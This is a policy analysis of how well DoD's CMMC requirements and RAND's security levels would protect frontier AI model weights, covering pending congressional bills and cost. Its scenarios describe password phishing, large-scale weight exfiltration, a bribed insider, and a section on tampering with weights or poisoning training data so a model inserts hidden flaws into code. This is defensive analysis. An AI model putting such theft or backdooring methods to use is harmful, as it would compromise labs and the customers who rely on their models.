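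### Bills that would require labs to report more

Several members of Congress want DoD to know more about its AI suppliers' security. Vincent describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would apply to companies that have AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet some other conditions. These companies would have to tell DoD how they protect their models and who has access to the weights. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate, and report any theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it.

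The bill's reach could depend on how DoD measured the value of a deal. The 2025 awards pass the $100 million threshold if DoD counts their ceilings, but perhaps not if it counts what it has spent. Under the bill, DoD would learn much more about a company's security than it does from CMMC's yearly affirmation. But the bill's security guidance would be voluntary, so a company with poor security could apparently comply by describing it accurately.

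Gillibrand had introduced a related bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on June 2. According to the legislative tracking site PolicyRisk, it would require incident reports under new and existing AI development contracts, and companies would have to say whether anyone had accessed or altered model weights. The site listed no cosponsors.

Section 1513 does not mention the labs' own employees. A proposal by Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have DoD advise AI contractors on vetting staff, controlling access and spotting unusual behavior. It states that no contractor would have to follow the advice.

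Jackson offered the amendment to the fiscal year 2027 defense authorization bill, which the House passed 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House bill would create a DoD program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The law firm Wiley found an early draft vague, apart from its protection for people who disclose problems (*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, 2026).

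The Senate Armed Services Committee wants DoD to write security standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The committee's summary of the AI provisions does not mention model weights, though the bill itself might. The bill would also create grants to help small companies pay for CMMC Level 2 certification. DoD stopped requiring that certification a month after the committee sent the bill to the Senate. A vote to begin debate on the bill failed 50 to 46 on July 14, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the Democrats' leader objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's overall cost, so the delay had little to do with AI.

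Other proposals would not depend on DoD's purchases. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to help AI companies work together against espionage, including model theft (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). Cooperation could help one lab recognize an attack that another had already suffered. The same month, Senator Mark Warner put forward the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, meant to improve how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents.

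A broader draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would make developers report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to the business news site PYMNTS. If the theft of weights counted as such an incident, even labs that sold nothing to DoD would have to report it, but only after the weights had been stolen.

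## How much protection each level would give model weights

Meeting the CMMC requirements would give a lab's weights some protection, but how much depends on who tried to steal them. RAND's 2024 study of model weights proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and defined each by the attacker it should probably stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions, which include roughly how many people and how large a budget each kind of attacker would have for a single operation.

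| Level | Attacker | Upper limit of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary work | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
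| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority target | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

Insiders usually have far less money and skill than a criminal group, but they start with access. The study puts them at SL3 because defending against them takes about as much effort as defending against such a group.

For each level, RAND lists the minimum measures a lab would need, in addition to those for the levels below. The lists are based mainly on the judgment of experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND says the lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

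The levels are still in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed them "weight security levels" in a July 2026 report, to distinguish them from a new scale for protecting research ideas. Other researchers have begun to turn the top level into a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts with requirements that a lab must plan for years in advance, such as building facilities and buying hardware.

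### Where the CMMC levels fall

RAND lists the measures in NIST SP 800-171 and those in CMMC Level 3 as two of the about 40 items that SL3 adds to the lower levels. DoD had not finished Level 3 at the time of the study, but RAND expected it to be useful against "persistent nonstate actors". That rating is lower than Level 3's purpose would suggest, since NIST wrote the underlying requirements with state attackers in mind.

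The study did not rate any CMMC level as a whole, so the last column of this table is an inference from comparing the two sets of requirements.

| CMMC level | Place in the RAND lists | Probable protection for weights by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | None | Below SL1, because its 15 requirements do not include multifactor authentication |
| Level 2 | Its measures are one item in SL3 | SL1 and much of SL2, but without SL2's hardware security keys or outside penetration test |
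| Level 3 | Its measures are one item in SL3 | Above SL2 in places, but short of SL3, because researchers could still read the weights directly |

A company at Level 2 or 3 would have some measures beyond SL2. But RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, since a thief needs only one way in.

Section 1513's strictest tier must come close to the protection of national security systems, which is much stronger than what CMMC requires. RAND lists FedRAMP High, a strict federal standard for cloud services, under SL4, and protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence under SL5. The strictest tier would therefore probably fall between SL4 and SL5. Protection fit for top secret material is only one item in SL5, which RAND considered impossible to achieve in 2024.

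### A theft with a stolen password

Suppose a lab keeps a model's weights, a one-terabyte file, on servers that meet Level 2. A hacker steals an engineer's password, logs in, reaches the server with the weights and copies the file out.

Under requirement 3.5.3, the engineer needs a second factor as well as the password to log in over the network. But the lab can choose a one-time code, and an attacker with a fake login page can collect the password and code and use both before the code expires. At SL2, RAND recommends hardware security keys, which resist this attack because they respond only to the genuine site. The engineer would also have to use the key again before any sensitive action taken more than about a minute after the last check.

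At Level 3, requirement 3.1.2e allows access only from equipment that the company owns or issues. The hacker would then have to take over the engineer's work laptop, which is harder than logging in from elsewhere. The rule addresses a real weakness. According to RAND, the breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's personal computer, where media software lacked a fix released more than two years earlier. But the rule would not stop a hacker who got malicious code onto the work laptop.

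The hacker next has to reach the weights. Under requirement 3.1.5, on least privilege, a sales employee's password should not give access to them. But an engineer who works on the model may need that access, and a hacker using the engineer's account would have it too. Even with the isolation that Level 3 also requires, under 3.13.4e, the engineer's account would still have an approved route to the weights.

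Unlike either NIST standard, RAND's proposed SL3 would prevent even authorized researchers from opening the weights file directly. They could use software that runs the model and returns the results, or run their own code on a machine that releases only a little data. They could also work in a room with no outside connections, where guards make sure that nobody carries storage devices in or out. A hacker with the engineer's password could misuse the model but could not read its weights in bulk.

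The study also proposes letting at most 100 people use the machine with restricted output, 50 use the isolated room and 20 make copies. SP 800-171 sets no such limits. Some of the experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable.

Requirement 3.1.3 applies most directly to copying the file out. Under it, a company must control the flow of CUI "in accordance with approved authorizations". The guidance reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2* suggests limiting transfers between organizations according to what the data contains and how it is structured. Together, 3.1.3 and the rule that blocks unapproved connections should stop a transfer to an unknown server, but they might not stop one to a cloud storage service that the lab already uses, where the hacker could also have an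 account. At Level 3, the lab would also have to control transfers between separate zones of its network, under 3.1.3e.

None of these requirements limits how much data may leave. An ordinary one-gigabit connection can carry a terabyte in a little over two hours. The lab's logs should record the transfer, and a Level 3 security team might notice it, but an analyst on call at home may not see the alert until the copy is complete.

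RAND suggests limits that would make copying much slower. For example, a server could release only 400 kilobytes an hour, so copying this file would take about 285 years. Another limit would give each approved researcher one gigabyte a month and allow no more than about 50 such accounts.

The second limit is weaker than it looks. A thief can compress weights and still have a good model, and even part of a model may be dangerous. The study therefore advises labs to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size, which for this model is 100 gigabytes. A hacker with one stolen account would need more than eight years to copy that much, but a hacker who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in two months. At SL4, the study calls for a limit that is enforced in hardware and applies to all connections together, which would fix this weakness if the lab sets the limit low enough.

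The experts also disagreed about such limits. Some thought they would be an extremely useful defense and barely affect normal work, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and seriously harm legitimate use. SL3's restrictions on reading the weights file probably matter more than the exact rate, because without them a single account can be enough to steal the weights.

### A bribed engineer

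If a foreign intelligence service bribes the engineer instead, most of these defenses don't help, because the engineer already has the second factor, the work laptop and permission to use the server. Level 2 still restricts memory sticks and requires logs that trace each action to a person. These measures could deter someone who expects to be caught, but not someone who plans to leave the country before anyone reads the logs.

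Level 3 adds less here than its name suggests, because DoD left out dual authorization and enhanced screening. For SL3, RAND recommends that at least two people approve changes to sensitive code, that security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect, and that employees with access to the weights undergo extensive screening every six months. Two bribed employees could still approve each other's changes, but recruiting two is riskier for the foreign intelligence service because either might report the attempt.

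Colleagues can also help. RAND cites a DoD finding that in almost 40 percent of cases in which employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. This supports training staff to report such behavior, but it also suggests that nobody noticed anything in most cases, so a lab could not rely on reports alone.

The study does not count insiders among the attackers that SL2 should stop, and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. CMMC Level 2 protects against insiders no better than SL2 does, which is another reason to place it no higher.

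### Tampering with the weights

An attacker might prefer to change the weights, for example so that the model puts hidden flaws into software it writes for certain customers. SP 800-171's controls on logins and system changes would hinder an outsider. But because NIST tailored that standard to confidentiality, the lab would not have to check that the weights were still the ones it had trained.

Level 3 would help a little more, through requirement 3.14.1e on software integrity. A lab that cryptographically signed its weights file could detect any later change to it. However, a lab could argue that the requirement doesn't cover weights because they are data, not software. A signature also wouldn't help if an attacker had altered the training data, because the lab would be signing weights that were already compromised.

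The RAND study considered only theft, so its levels do not fill this gap. It does recommend comparing security software with a protected master copy, and notes that a lab could extend this method to protect the integrity of its other systems. Section 1513 explicitly covers tampering and poisoned data, so DoD will need other sources for that part of its framework.

### What the labs say, and who checks

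In 2024, RAND observed that labs' voluntary safety policies tied security to the risk a model posed but did not yet define concrete plans for security measures. Anthropic's policy includes a security standard, ASL-3, for its more capable models. Under this standard, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal weights, and it evaluates whether it has met that aim. "Most attackers" probably excludes the strongest states, which would put the standard nearer to SL3 than SL4. In an August 2025 framework, another developer promises measures such as encrypting unreleased weights. The framework allows but does not require independent assessment.

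These documents describe what the companies intend to do, which may differ from what they have done. In the talk *Security*, hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, one of the people behind the SL5 standard said that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, but that she expected them to move the weights into data centers. Any lab that still kept weights on researchers' own machines would fail one of the most basic requirements of SL2, which is to store weights only on servers. It could still meet Level 2 of CMMC, which allows CUI on a laptop if the company encrypts it.

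The speaker could only estimate the labs' security, because their level was "not publicly stated anywhere". No leading lab appears to have published an outside assessment detailed enough to place the lab on the RAND scale. California's law requires disclosure but not inspection, and the yearly audits in Illinois do not start until 2028.

It is therefore unclear whether Level 2 would make a lab do anything new. Many of RAND's experts believed organizations had already adopted many of the measures at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think most frontier developers may already follow the industry practices at the bottom of their own scale. If so, Level 2 would mainly add verification and a few specific duties, such as using federally tested encryption and writing a full security plan.

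This evidence is weak, however, because 14 of the 32 experts in the earlier study worked for frontier AI companies, and DoD officials once believed that their contractors were complying too. An assessor might find that a lab had multifactor authentication everywhere except on one old research cluster that still held a copy of the weights, in which case verification would lead directly to a new control.

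### Whether the template fits

The biggest objection to using CMMC for model weights is that it is too weak to stop the likely thief. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 SL4-type operations a year. A leading lab would be an obvious target for such an operation, and even CMMC Level 3 falls short of SL3. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, eight of which are probably feasible only for attackers at SL4 or above. A lab that defended itself only against criminals might not have considered those eight.

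The requirements also go out of date. DoD still enforces a version of SP 800-171 from 2020. According to GAO, the organizations that train assessors could need up to a year to update their courses and exams after DoD adopts a new version. Outdated requirements matter more for an AI lab than for a machine shop, because defenses for AI models are changing quickly, while a shop's drawings and computers change slowly. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favored confidential computing, in which the weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip that runs only approved code. The technology was not ready for commercial use on AI chips in mid-2024. Once it is ready, assessors who work from a fixed list give a lab no credit for adopting it. Thiergart and colleagues argue that security standards for AI data centers need to be easy to update and specific to how labs use them.

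NIST also wrote the standard for information that people read, send and store, but weights are one huge file that many chips use at once while customers wait for answers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data center designed for this use, with strictly separated parts joined by data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. The paper argues that operators could build such a center now with proven technology. But because it would have fixed software and few outside connections, the paper recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general commercial use.

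The main argument for using CMMC as a template is that it holds companies to their promises. If an assessor finds that an administrator logged in with only a password, an executive who signed a statement to the contrary has to explain it. It is harder for an outsider to show that a lab has failed to be "highly protected". A regulator could keep CMMC's use of specific requirements, signed statements and outside assessments, but replace most of the 110 requirements with measures designed for weights.

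The score would need more changes. CMMC deducts points for each unmet requirement and refuses a certificate over most of the larger gaps, but it grants a conditional one while a company fixes up to 22 one-point gaps. With model weights, a one-point gap could be serious if it exposed a second copy of the file, because a thief would take that copy. RAND proposes a stricter test based on independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. A lab would need two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Testers would attack each layer separately, and the whole system would fail the test if any layer failed. This would make a certificate more meaningful, but it would leave more to the testers' judgment than a checklist does.

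RAND warns that an overly prescriptive security framework can distract a company from its particular weaknesses, and that an overly flexible one can leave a company insecure even if it follows the instructions. CMMC seems closer to being too prescriptive, and most labs' own policies seem closer to being too flexible.

### A handful of companies

DoD suspended outside assessments partly because it thought there were too few assessors for tens of thousands of companies. That reason hardly applies to the few frontier labs. DIBCAC assessed 357 companies between mid-2019 and October 2024, or nearly 70 a year. Inspecting ten labs every year would add about a seventh to its yearly assessments, although each lab would take far longer to inspect than a typical contractor.

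Testers with the right skills would be in short supply. DIBCAC's staff mostly check the 110 requirements, but RAND wants testers who can imitate the attackers a lab faces, including people with experience of intelligence agencies at SL4. Few people have that background, and many who do already work for the government or could earn more at the labs. RAND expects labs to need the national security community's help to reach SL5. An essay published by IFP, a think tank, proposes a national "sprint" toward that level.

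Some of the people best able to write the requirements work for the companies that would have to meet them. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI labs, national security leaders and data center operators. Without the labs, the project might produce rules that nobody could follow while running a large model. But the labs have an interest in keeping compliance costs low, so someone else should make the final decision on the requirements.

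Cost is also less of an obstacle for rich labs than for small contractors. SBA's highest estimate of what a small company would spend to comply with Level 2 is about $594,000, less than 1 percent of the reported cost of training GPT-4. A lab would spend much more than a small company, especially at higher levels. For SL3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the workforce, whichever is larger, so a lab with 3,000 employees would need a team of 150, which a rich lab can afford.

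A lab may be less willing to accept slower research. According to RAND, much of the popular software for finding faults in models and studying how they work would not meet the SL3 rules because it needs full access to the weights. Some of that work makes models safer. The experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Labs would therefore complain about falling behind competitors, rather than about small firms' budgets as the defense industry has. Section 1513 already directs DoD to consider that concern about competition.

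The number of labs also somewhat understates how many companies would need checking, because each lab depends on many others. At SL3, RAND wants every supplier whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the lab itself, and wants the lab to monitor its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. That could add cloud companies, chip makers, software vendors and maintenance contractors, some as small as the machine shop with twenty employees. Government staff could inspect the labs and the largest data centers, but would probably have to leave many of the smaller suppliers to the labs or to private assessors.
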